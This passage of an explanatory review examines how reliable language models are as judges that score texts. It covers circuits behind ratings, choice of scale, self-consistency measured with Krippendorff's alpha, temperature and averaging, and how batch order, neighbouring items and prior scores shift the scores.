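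In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, then answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The contradiction is mild, since 3 is the middle of the scale.

To find out which internal connections carry the judgement, the researchers used pairs of texts with the same number of tokens and opposite labels, such as a five-star and a one-star review. They treated the model as a network of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each token. For each connection, they estimated how much the mean rating would change if the connection carried the signal from text A instead of text B:

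effect ≈ (S_A − S_B) · ∇R

S is the sending component's output for each text, and ∇R is the sensitivity of the mean rating to changes at the receiving component. If the outputs differ by (2, −1) and the sensitivities are (0.3, 0.1), the estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 points.

This is only an approximation, so Feldhus and colleagues tested the connections it ranked highest. They ran the model on text B, set those connections to their values from text A, and measured how much of the difference in ratings this recovered. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of it. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections for the grammar task. The method failed for Gemma-3-12B on reviews and helpfulness, and worked less well for Llama on reviews and logic.

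They then compared the connections behind the 1-to-5 ratings with those behind the category answers. They call the overlap the Latent Evaluator and the rest Task Formatters. In the grammar task, Gemma-3-12B had 3 attention heads in the overlap, 9 used only for ratings and 5 used only for yes or no. The researchers propose that the model first forms a judgement that doesn't depend on the format, then converts it into a digit or a word through format-specific connections near the end. If they are right, the inconsistency arises mostly in the conversion.

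### Moving a judgement from one format to another

If the overlap holds a shared judgement, that judgement should transfer between formats. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the activity of the shared components while a model rated a good text, then inserted that activity while the same model answered a category question about a bad text. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed to the positive label. An asterisk marks results from 26 texts or fewer.

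| Model | Grammar | Logic | Similarity | Reviews | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100* | 99 | 100 | 66 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25* | 4 | not reported | 0 | 22* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 | 4 | 50 | 0 | 8* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92* | 4 | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 5* |

For Qwen2.5-7B, this is strong causal evidence that the two formats use a common signal. For the other four models, the transfer changed fewer than half of the answers in 16 of 19 cases. Feldhus and colleagues mostly attribute the failures to the final conversion, which they think rejects the inserted activity. But if failed transfers count only against the conversion, the test can hardly refute the theory of a shared judgement. The failures could equally mean that the overlap in those models holds a judgement tied to one format, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

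They also point to the logic task's three possible answers and suggest that the transfer fails when several labels compete. However, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer almost every time on that task, and Qwen2.5-14B rarely changed its answer on the similarity task, which has only two options.

Transferring a positive category answer into a rating prompt had weaker effects. The mean rating rose for most texts in 17 of 24 cases, but the most likely rating reached 4 or 5 for fewer than 7% of texts in all but two cases. Small shifts in the probabilities can easily leave the printed digit unchanged, so the researchers expected few changes to it. For Qwen2.5-7B on the grammar task, the mean rating fell by 0.64 points, which the researchers don't explain.

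In another experiment, a steering vector derived from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rating for logic from 2.75 to 4.94. Random vectors of the same size lowered the ratings in all 20 runs on Gemma-3-12B, so the direction of the vector mattered. Judgements of different qualities therefore seem to share a general direction from bad to good. But a vector derived from yes-or-no prompts mostly failed to raise the 1-to-5 ratings. Feldhus and colleagues see this as further evidence of a separate conversion step, although if the judgement were independent of format, this vector should arguably have raised the ratings too.

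To check whether the shared components do anything besides judging, the researchers switched them off and tested the models' factual knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48%, but switching off an equal number of random components reduced it to about 20%. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 79% to 18%, compared with a fall to 56% when random components were switched off. The judging part is therefore not cleanly separate from factual knowledge in every model.

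These experiments identify connections that help distinguish clearly good texts from clearly bad ones. They don't establish how a model chooses between a 6 and a 7, because the pairs left out intermediate cases. They also compare a 1-to-5 scale only with categories, so they can't explain why scores differ between a 0-to-5 scale and a 0-to-10 scale.

The paper suggests reading the judgement from inside the model to bypass the output format, but a simpler method agreed better with human labels in the paper's own comparison. This method averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the weighted average had a higher rank correlation with the labels than the internal reading did in 13, and it also beat the most likely digit in 14.

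### Is a scale from 0 to 5 better?

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. All three allowed fractions, so each could express equally fine distinctions. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items on every scale. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral-7B. The items came in equal numbers from six tasks covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, open-ended answers and summaries.

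They measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with a version of the intraclass correlation (ICC) that penalises differences in level:

ICC = (M_items − M_error) / (M_items + M_error + (2/n)(M_raters − M_error))

The three M terms are the mean squares for differences between the n items, for differences between the two sets of scores, and for the remaining error. If people give three texts 1, 2 and 3 and the models give them 2, 3 and 4, Pearson's correlation is 1. The mean squares are 2 for the items, 1.5 for the sets of scores and 0 for error, so the ICC is only 0.67.

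| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Average distance as a share of the scale | Reliability of the human average | Reliability of the model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best, but its average distance from the human scores was only about one percentage point smaller than the 0-to-10 scale's. With 150 items, a rough 95% interval for an agreement of 0.85 is about 0.80 to 0.89. The comparison between scales is somewhat more precise than this interval suggests, because everyone scored the same items, but the 0-to-5 scale's lead of 0.013 over the 0-to-100 scale is still too small to rely on.

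The human raters may also account for part of the 0-to-10 scale's weakness. The reliability of the six men's average dropped from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, while the women's barely changed. The models agreed with each other slightly more on the 0-to-10 scale than on the other two.

The best scale also depended on the task and the model. A scale of 0 to 5 gave the highest agreement in four of the six tasks, but 0 to 100 was best for sentence similarity and 0 to 10 for open-ended answers. Only three of the six models did best on 0 to 5 alone.

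A model's scores changed most between scales when the criteria were vague. On the full datasets, the average agreement between a model's scores on the three scales was 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 for open-ended answers, where Mistral's was as low as 0.48.

### From toxicity to anger

Li and colleagues did not test ratings of how angry or joyful a text was. Their closest task was rating toxicity, which also ranges from absent to extreme. Agreement with human ratings was 0.862 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.834 on 0 to 100 and 0.832 on 0 to 10. These figures come from only 25 texts, so they are weak evidence for using a 0 to 5 scale to rate intensity.

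Jo and colleagues ran a larger test on newer models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The models scored 5,000 online comments for toxicity, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, and the researchers converted every score to a position between 0 and 1 on its scale. Changing one feature of the scale moved the scores by about 0.10 on average, or one point on a 0-to-10 scale, and moved about 20% of the texts into a different third of the scale. Toxicity scores were the most sensitive to these changes.

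Some of this movement is unavoidable rounding, because half of the scales allowed only whole numbers and the shortest had three points. Even if a model's underlying judgements were evenly spread and never changed, rounding them to three points would move each one by 0.125 on average and put one text in six into a different third of the scale.

However, rounding can't explain why toxicity was especially sensitive to negative numbers, because the scales with and without them had the same number of points. A likely explanation is that a harmless comment has no toxicity, so 0 seems the natural score, but 0 is the middle of a scale from −5 to +5. The same confusion could affect anger, which also has no obvious negative side. The absence of this confusion may also explain why toxicity scores were so stable in Li and colleagues' study, where every scale started at 0 and allowed fractions.

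Jo and colleagues also tested whether vague criteria cause the shifts by giving the models detailed rubrics that divided each attribute into several dimensions. The rubrics didn't make the scores less sensitive to the scale, which fits Feldhus and colleagues' idea that converting a judgement into a number is part of the problem. However, the rubrics explained what to look for in a text, while the instructions about the scale stayed the same. Clearer scale anchors, or example texts for particular scores, might still help.

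More reasoning reduced the sensitivity in the open models. This may be a trade-off for anyone measuring intensity, because in Wang and colleagues' experiments reasoning narrowed the probability distribution over scores and often made the mean less accurate.

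## Scoring the same text again: how often a model disagrees with itself

An LLM judge that spreads its probability over 6, 7 and 8 will sometimes give the same email different scores. How often two runs agree is a poor measure of this problem. If a judge gives nearly every email a 7, a second run will usually match the first even if the judge can't distinguish between the emails.

### Agreement beyond chance

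Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between scores for the same text. D_e is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of text. An alpha of 1 means no disagreement, and an alpha of 0 means two scores for the same text differ as much as scores for different texts.

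*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people label ten items 0 or 1. They disagree on four items, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 0.4. Of their twenty labels, fourteen are 0 and six are 1, so two labels drawn at random differ with a probability of 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442 = 0.095, barely better than chance, although the two people agreed on 60% of the items.

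With scores, the size of a disagreement matters too. The interval version of alpha squares the difference, so 7 against 8 counts as 1 and 7 against 10 counts as 9. The ordinal version uses ranks, which suits scales with uneven steps. The nominal version treats all mismatches alike. In another of Krippendorff's examples, the same ratings give an alpha of 0.743 in the nominal version, 0.815 in the ordinal and 0.849 in the interval. Researchers measure a model's self-consistency by treating its repeated runs as different raters.

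An alpha of 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement, and many researchers draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. At 0.8, the runs disagree a fifth as much as expected by chance. The threshold is a convention, and a stricter one makes sense when mistakes are serious. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for people who code texts by hand, lists sample sizes for minimum alphas of 0.667, 0.8 and 0.9.

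Alpha can be low even when the disagreements are small. If all the texts are about equally angry, D_e is small, and differences of a single point can bring alpha close to 0.

### Three runs with the same prompt

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tested three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-32B and a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Each model judged the same material three times with the same prompt at a temperature of 0.6. In one task, it decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. In another, it picked the better of two chatbot conversations from the MT-Bench collection or declared a tie. The table gives the alphas.

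| Judge | Is the summary consistent? | Which conversation is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3 | 0.788 | 0.563 |

None of them reaches 0.8. On MT-Bench, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. If no case received three different verdicts, two of its runs agreed about 74% of the time on average.

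On the summary task, adding examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning left the alphas almost unchanged. Early tests with up to ten runs also gave similar values, as expected, since extra runs give a more precise estimate of the noise but don't make any single run less noisy.

A third task, unlike these two, used a numerical scale. The models scored summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, with a separate prompt for each quality. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 version were highly self-consistent on coherence and factual consistency but very inconsistent on fluency. Llama was the most self-consistent of the three models only on fluency.

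Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that a judge's reliability depends heavily on which quality it rates. That seems right, but we can't tell from the alphas why agreement on fluency was so low. The models may not have applied a consistent standard, or most of the summaries may have been about equally fluent, which would lower alpha even if the scores rarely moved by more than a point. The same ambiguity would arise when rating disgust in ordinary work emails, since most of them contain hardly any. Reporting the typical difference in points between repeated scores alongside alpha would help separate the two explanations.

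### Ten scores for the same response

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured the variation in numerical scores more directly. Twelve open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters rated the quality of responses to 5,000 prompts on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. Each model scored every response ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

Even the most stable models, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, gave a response its most frequent score in only 70 to 80% of runs. For Llama 8B and Prometheus 7B, which was trained specifically to judge, the share was only 40 to 50%. These figures slightly overstate the models' consistency, because the most frequent score comes from the same ten runs it is compared with.

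Every prompt came with two responses, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. The judges scored each response separately, and Girrbach and colleagues checked whether the preferred one got the higher score. Their results for two of the judges are below.

| Judge and scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Other response higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
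| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Ties were common because the scores bunched near the top of the scale. Some judges gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. A finer scale helps only if the judge can distinguish responses that finely. The longer scale halved InternLM's ties, but the newly separated pairs were in the wrong order about as often as the right one. For Llama, most of the newly separated pairs were in the right order.

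### Setting the temperature to zero

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the program always picks the most likely token, reduces the variation and needs only one run, but it doesn't remove all the variation. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare pairs of responses to 29 tasks, 50 times at a temperature of 1 and 10 times at zero. The share of runs that differed from the majority verdict fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

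Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the servers, where tiny numerical differences can change a close decision. However, the main experiment also shuffled the order of the two responses between runs. If the test at a temperature of zero did the same, the order may have caused some of the flips. *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), provides cleaner evidence that the servers matter. Its judge, GPT-4o Mini, gave varying scores at a temperature of zero even with a fixed random seed, which is meant to make the sampling repeatable.

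Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that turning off sampling also makes judgements less accurate. They compared the models' verdicts on summaries with human labels, using balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries. The ± values are standard deviations across the three runs.

| Judge | One run with sampling | No sampling | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
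| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% ± 2.06 | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen | 69.8% ± 0.50 | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3 | 79.4% ± 0.32 | 79.2% | 80.6% |

The losses from turning off sampling are no larger than the ordinary differences between runs, so they are weak evidence of harm. The gain of 1.2 to 2.5 points from using a majority vote instead of a single run is more convincing. A judge at temperature zero can't get that gain because its runs are nearly identical.

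### Averaging several runs

For numerical scores, the equivalent of a majority vote is the average. If single scores have a standard deviation of σ and the runs are independent, the average of k runs has a standard deviation of σ/√k, so halving the noise takes four times as many runs.

Yagubyan's two models also scored each response 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. The scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6, which gives a single score a 95% margin of about ±1.2 points. Averaging four runs would reduce the margin to ±0.6, and averaging sixteen to ±0.3. Most of these responses scored around 9, where the top of the scale limits upward variation, so scores in the middle of a scale could vary more.

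Choosing between two similar texts can take even more runs. In Yagubyan's comparisons, a single run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90%, and reaching 95% took eleven. For the 15 tasks with the least stable verdicts, 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%.

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a space-mission problem five times each. The paper reports a large benefit from averaging, with reliability rising from 0.748 for a single run to 0.937 for the average of five. The second figure is exactly what the Spearman–Brown formula given earlier predicts from the first, so it isn't separate evidence that averaging works. The single-run figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 20 solutions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.87.

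Averaging over many texts also reduces the noise, without repeated runs. Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o Mini score 200 answers per task ten times on several measures, each from 0 to 1. The scores for a single answer had a standard deviation of about 0.05 between runs, but the 95% confidence intervals for the averages over all the answers were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, depending on the measure. That is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones.

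The judge's disagreement with itself is too large for the benchmark to reliably separate models with close scores. The benchmark compares 39 models, and their overall scores for question answering range from 0.49 to 0.70, so neighbours in the ranking are about 0.006 apart on average. Running the judge again could easily swap two of them. The overall scores also include measures that need no LLM judge, which should reduce the effect, but Dalerci and colleagues still recommend treating the ranking as broad tiers. The same caution applies to comparing two prompts whose texts differ in average anger by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

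### Reading the score without sampling it

The probability-weighted mean from the previous section needs only one request to give the average that many runs at a temperature of 1 would approach. This holds only if the model prints the score without writing out its reasoning first.

Girrbach and colleagues compared this mean with two other ways of getting a score without sampling. One asks whether the response is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The other, called a probe, reads the score from the model's activations at the point where it is about to print its rating. In its simplest form, a probe is a weighted sum:

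score = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers learned from examples. Without changing the judge, the researchers trained the probes on pairs of responses to give the preferred response a high score and the other a low score.

For each method, the table gives the average share of response pairs it put in the right order and its average correlation with ratings by people or GPT-4. The researchers broke ties between printed scores at random.

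| Judge | Printed score, 1 to 10 | Probability-weighted mean | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74%, 0.59 | 80%, 0.59 | 76%, 0.52 | 80%, 0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.29 | 78%, 0.46 | 78%, 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76%, 0.61 | 80%, 0.60 | 75%, 0.53 | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78%, 0.63 | 82%, 0.64 | 74%, 0.52 | not tested |

For three of the four judges, using the probability-weighted mean instead of the printed score raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by 4 to 6 percentage points but hardly changed the correlation. The mean helps mainly by separating responses that would otherwise tie, which matters much more for choosing the best of several texts than for placing each text at the right point on a scale.

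The weighted mean failed badly for Qwen3 14B. When Girrbach and colleagues used it to rank responses from 22 models, the rankings had a correlation of −0.15 with GPT-5-Mini's, compared with 0.40 for the printed score. They blame poorly calibrated probabilities, but misreading the two-token "10" as a 1, the error discussed earlier, could be another cause. Prometheus didn't follow the prompt for the weighted mean at all, which the coverage check described earlier should catch.

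The probes worked even for these two judges. For Prometheus, a probe raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 66% to 73%. But probes require access to the model's activations and thousands of labelled examples, and their results varied considerably between training runs. For Phi-4 and Qwen3, the probes also correlated less well with the ratings than the printed scores did, probably because the probes learned only to separate good responses from bad ones, which pushes scores toward the extremes.

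The probability of "yes" has a similar weakness, since most of its values were close to 0 or 1, like the automatic emotion scores in the steering study. A probe for anger would need training texts with graded human ratings, not just pairs of angry and calm texts.

### What averaging leaves behind

All these methods can produce a stable score that is still wrong. Suppose a judge scores every text b points too high on average, and its runs also vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ. The expected squared error of an average over k runs is

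b² + σ²/k

With a bias of 2 points and a σ of 0.6, the typical error is √4.36 = 2.09 points for one run and √4.04 = 2.01 for the average of ten. Averaging more runs can't bring it below 2. Setting the temperature to zero or using the probability-weighted mean wouldn't remove the bias either. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), in which two small models scored each response three times from 0 to 100, reports the models' self-consistency separately from their agreement with people.

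In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the sources of scoring error by having twelve models each score 977 essays three times. The essays were practice for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam, and were scored from 0 to 1,000. Differences between runs made up only 7.8% of the variance in scores. Another 16.7% came from some models being harsher than others overall, and 14.3% from models disagreeing about particular essays. Averaging one model's runs reduces only the variance between runs.

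Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the essays the lowest scores, averaging 189 points below the human reference. With its three runs averaged, its root mean squared error was 243 points. If its runs vary as much as those of the average model in the study, removing all the remaining noise would lower this error by only about one point. Lowering the temperature wouldn't help much either, because reducing it from 0.7 to zero changed the average score by at most 9 points for each of the 11 models tested.

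Averaging scores from different models can cancel some of these biases. It may help more than averaging repeated runs of one model, since Dalerci and colleagues found that scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much between three judges as between runs of one judge. But biases cancel only if some models score too high and others too low. In Sunkavalli's study, 11 of the 12 models scored below the human reference, and the average over all 12 would be about 88 points too low.

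## How order and neighbouring items change a score

Many users save money by putting a batch of texts into one prompt and asking for a list of scores, which means paying for the instructions only once. When the model scores one text, its context also contains the other texts and the scores it has already written. Suppose an email is the twelfth of 25 that a model rates for anger. Its score could depend on its position in the list, which other emails are included, the order of those emails, and the eleven scores before it. These effects are separate from the random variation between identical runs, and they remain at a temperature of zero.

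### The same texts in different batches

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured these effects in five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, Granite-3.3-8B and GLM-4-9B. The models rated social media comments for harm on five levels, graded students' science answers as incorrect, partially correct or correct, and predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews from their text. Each task had 2,000 items. Every model scored each item alone and in batches of 25, with the items randomly grouped into batches three times.

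The researchers then turned the scores into decisions, such as whether a comment reached level 2 for harm (insults or harassment aimed at a person). Moving an item to a new random batch changed 11 to 22% of the decisions about harm and student answers, depending on the model and task. For comparison, they also renamed the items' labels or reworded the instructions, and the more disruptive of these edits changed only 4 to 8% of decisions.

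In one example, a student wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which the human grader accepted. Qwen3-4B graded the answer as correct when it was alone, as partially correct in two batches, and as correct again in a third. It gave each of these verdicts a probability of at least 0.85, so its confidence did not indicate that the verdict could change. Even among items that the model judged confidently when they were alone, 6 to 21% of decisions changed between batches across the harm and grading tasks.

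Star ratings were much more stable. A new batch changed only 3 to 4% of the decisions about whether a review had at least four stars. But the rating itself changed for 16 to 21% of reviews, usually to a neighbouring rating on the same side of the four-star threshold. This higher figure matters more for anyone who uses the number itself, as people usually do with intensity scores.

Larger models were somewhat more consistent. For four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, a new batch changed 6 to 15% of decisions about harm and student answers. Using smaller batches helped only a little. With five items per prompt, the five main models' decisions differed from those they made for the same item alone in 9 to 16% of cases, compared with 12 to 23% for batches of fifty.

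### How a small shift reverses a decision

Suppose a program flags every email that scores at least 7 for anger on a scale from 0 to 10. If an email scores 7.2 in one batch and 6.8 in another, the program flags it only in the first. The same 0.4-point shift from 3.2 to 2.8 would not affect whether an email is flagged. The number of emails flagged in one batch but not another therefore depends on how many score close to 7.

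Xie and Alanwar derive an approximate rule for this. They assume that every item has an underlying score, that these scores follow a normal distribution, and that the decision depends on whether the score exceeds a threshold. If D is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the batch instead of the item, two batches give different decisions with a probability of about

√(2D) / π · e^(−h²/2)

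Here h is the distance of the threshold from the average score, in standard deviations. When the threshold is at the average (h = 0), about 4.5% of decisions are reversed if D is 0.01 and about 14% if D is 0.10. Because of the square root, removing nine tenths of the batch's influence on the scores removes only about two thirds of the reversals.

An ordinary accuracy check can miss all of this. Xie and Alanwar compared the scores with human labels using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one. For the five main models, batching changed it by between −0.033 and +0.010. Accuracy can stay the same because the errors move to different items. If e_A and e_B are the shares of wrong decisions in two batches and e_AB is the share that is wrong in both, the share of decisions that change is

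e_A + e_B − 2e_AB

When a model gets 25% of items wrong in each of two batches and 15% wrong in both, 20% of its decisions change between them although its accuracy is the same. So a changed score isn't necessarily worse. For the four larger models, batching raised the AUROC for harm by 0.011 to 0.057, because it spread out scores that had often tied when the model rated each comment alone.

### Separating position, order and neighbours

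Xie and Alanwar changed some features of a batch while keeping others fixed, to find out which feature matters. The table shows their four comparisons and the results for Qwen3-8B on harm.

| Change to the batch | Item's position | Order of the neighbours | Which neighbours | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder only the neighbours | same | new | same | 9.3% |
| Reorder the whole batch | new | new | same | 12.8% |
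| Bring in new neighbours | same | new | new | 13.0% |
| Draw a new random batch | new | new | new | 14.9% |

Subtraction then gives the separate contributions. Let O, P and N be the variance in decisions that comes from the order of the neighbours, the item's position and the choice of neighbours. I is the extra variance from particular combinations of position and neighbours. If G is half the share of decisions that change, then

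- G(neighbours reordered) = O
- G(whole batch reordered) = O + P + I
- G(new neighbours) = O + N + I
- G(new random batch) = O + P + N + I

For Qwen3-8B, a new random batch changed 14.9% of decisions and reordering the whole batch changed 12.8%. The difference of 2.1 points is due to which neighbours were present. By the same calculation, 1.9 points are due to position. The remaining 10.9 points come mostly from the order of the neighbours.

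The researchers also calculated these shares for the underlying scores, which depend less on how many items lie near the threshold. They measured the dissimilarity between two batches' scores as 1 minus their correlation. In the harm and grading tasks, the order of the neighbours accounted for 0.42 to 0.69 of this dissimilarity and position for 0.09 to 0.32. They then scored every batch in nine different orders to measure the effect of the choice of neighbours more precisely, and found that this choice accounted for 0.11 to 0.22. How a batch is arranged therefore matters more than which items are in it.

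A measure the researchers chose before the experiment put the share for membership higher, at 0.22 to 0.44. They found that it gave too much weight to the first position, where scores are unusually stable. Reordering the neighbours changed only 4.0% of decisions for items in first position, compared with about 10 to 12% at the other positions they tested. The first item is the only one the model scores before writing any other score.

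### The scores already written

To test whether earlier scores themselves affect a later score, Xie and Alanwar edited the model's output partway through. They stopped the model just before it scored a target item, changed part of the context, and read the probabilities for the next digit. They did this for 200 items per task, each placed once in the middle of a batch and once at the end. The table gives the range of results across the five main models on the harm and grading tasks.

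| Edit | Decisions about the target that changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier scores taken from another batch, texts unchanged | 7–23% |
| Neighbouring texts taken from another batch, scores unchanged | 9–26% |
| Both taken from another batch | 9–22% |
| Earlier scores shuffled among the neighbours | 5–19% |
| Earlier scores lowered by one level where possible | 8–54% |
| Earlier scores replaced by those the same texts received alone | 2–12% |

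Both the texts and the scores influence the next score. But we can't use the percentages to work out how much of the total effect each one causes, because changing only one of them leaves scores that don't fit the texts. This mismatch seems to affect decisions too, because in seven of the ten combinations of model and task, changing both together affected fewer decisions than changing either one alone.

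A score from an earlier conversation can have a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. Others also described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew the prior score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

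The added lines lowered the average scores of seven of the eight models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. The size of the drop in average score did not reliably predict the drop in pass rate. Gemma-2-9B's average fell by only 0.07 points, about 1% of the scale, but its pass rate fell by 5.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1's average fell further, by 0.27 points, but its pass rate fell by only 4.4 percentage points.

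Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this as anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number seen beforehand, but the judge may be reacting mainly to the information that the text has failed before. In the few models and tasks whose probabilities they examined, adding the lines shifted those probabilities markedly, while changing the prior score within the failing range made comparatively little difference. In a further test on one model and task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the added lines reduced the effect. It is therefore safer to keep earlier scores out of the judge's prompt in a loop that revises a text until it reaches the requested intensity.

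### Several ratings of one text

Scores can also influence each other when a model rates one text for several qualities in a single answer, such as anger, disgust and sadness. In an early demonstration, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024, *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*) asked GPT-4 to rate news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order. GPT-4's ratings for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

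GPT-4 might confuse the two qualities even in separate prompts, so this doesn't prove that the copying came from the earlier score. In a more direct test, Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a list of ratings and varied the position of coherence in the list. The rank correlation between its coherence ratings and the experts' was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when last. Later ratings were slightly worse, but the effect was much smaller than one might expect from the correlation of 0.979.

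In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) compared joint and separate ratings. Four OpenAI models scored a description of a new business from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, such as its team and finances. The researchers requested either all ten scores in one prompt or each score in its own prompt, and collected 30 answers for each version. They measured the gap between the two sets of scores with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points the scores in one set would have to move to match the other.

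The gap was larger than chance would explain for 31 of the 40 combinations of model and criterion. Most gaps were below 10 points, but GPT-4o's scores for the structure of the summary differed by 15.3 points and its scores for investment potential by 14.0. GPT-5's largest gap was 9.6.

Changing the order of the criteria within the joint prompt also significantly changed all ten scores for the older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, by up to 12.3 points. For GPT-5, it changed five scores, by at most 4.5 points. Camuffo and colleagues used only one business description, so the sizes of these changes may not apply to other texts. The result is still a good reason to rate emotions in separate prompts when a study depends on telling them apart, for example when checking whether a steering vector for anger also produces disgust.

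### High scores at the front

The harm and grading results show how often scores change, but not whether items in particular positions tend to score higher. Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, looked for such patterns in the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3 and Amazon Nova Pro. The models scored each passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. They scored each passage alone, in a smaller batch, or in one batch with all the other passages for that query.

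When the passages stayed in the order a search system returned them, GPT-4o's batched scores were close to its single-item scores, though slightly higher at the front and the end. Claude Sonnet 3 and Nova Pro scored most passages far lower in a batch than alone, except at the very front. Relevance can't explain the differences between batched and single-item scores, even though search systems usually put the most relevant passages first, because both sets of scores are for the same passages.

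Splitting the list into consecutive batches made scores peak at the start of each batch. If a user divided 90 emails into three batches of 30 without shuffling them, emails 1, 31 and 61 could get higher scores just because each came first in its batch. If the emails were in date order, the peaks could look like real bursts of anger.

When Korikov and colleagues put 90 passages in one prompt in random order, the models hardly distinguished relevant passages from irrelevant ones near the end. With 30 passages per prompt, they distinguished them fairly well throughout. These models are old, and newer ones may handle longer batches.

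### Training a model to ignore the order

In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) tried to train the model so that its scores depended less on order. Their main experiment also used search results. For each query, Qwen3-4B graded 100 documents from 0 to 3 in five batches of 20, and they used the probability-weighted mean grade as each document's score. They kept every document above a fixed threshold, then shuffled the documents and repeated the process. Because they shuffled all 100 documents before dividing them into batches, a document's neighbours could change along with its position.

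The overlap between the sets of documents kept under different orders is the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For the untrained model, this overlap was only 0.44, so two sets of ten documents would have about six in common.

The researchers' training method, order-consistency supervised fine-tuning, shows the model the same batch in several orders and minimises

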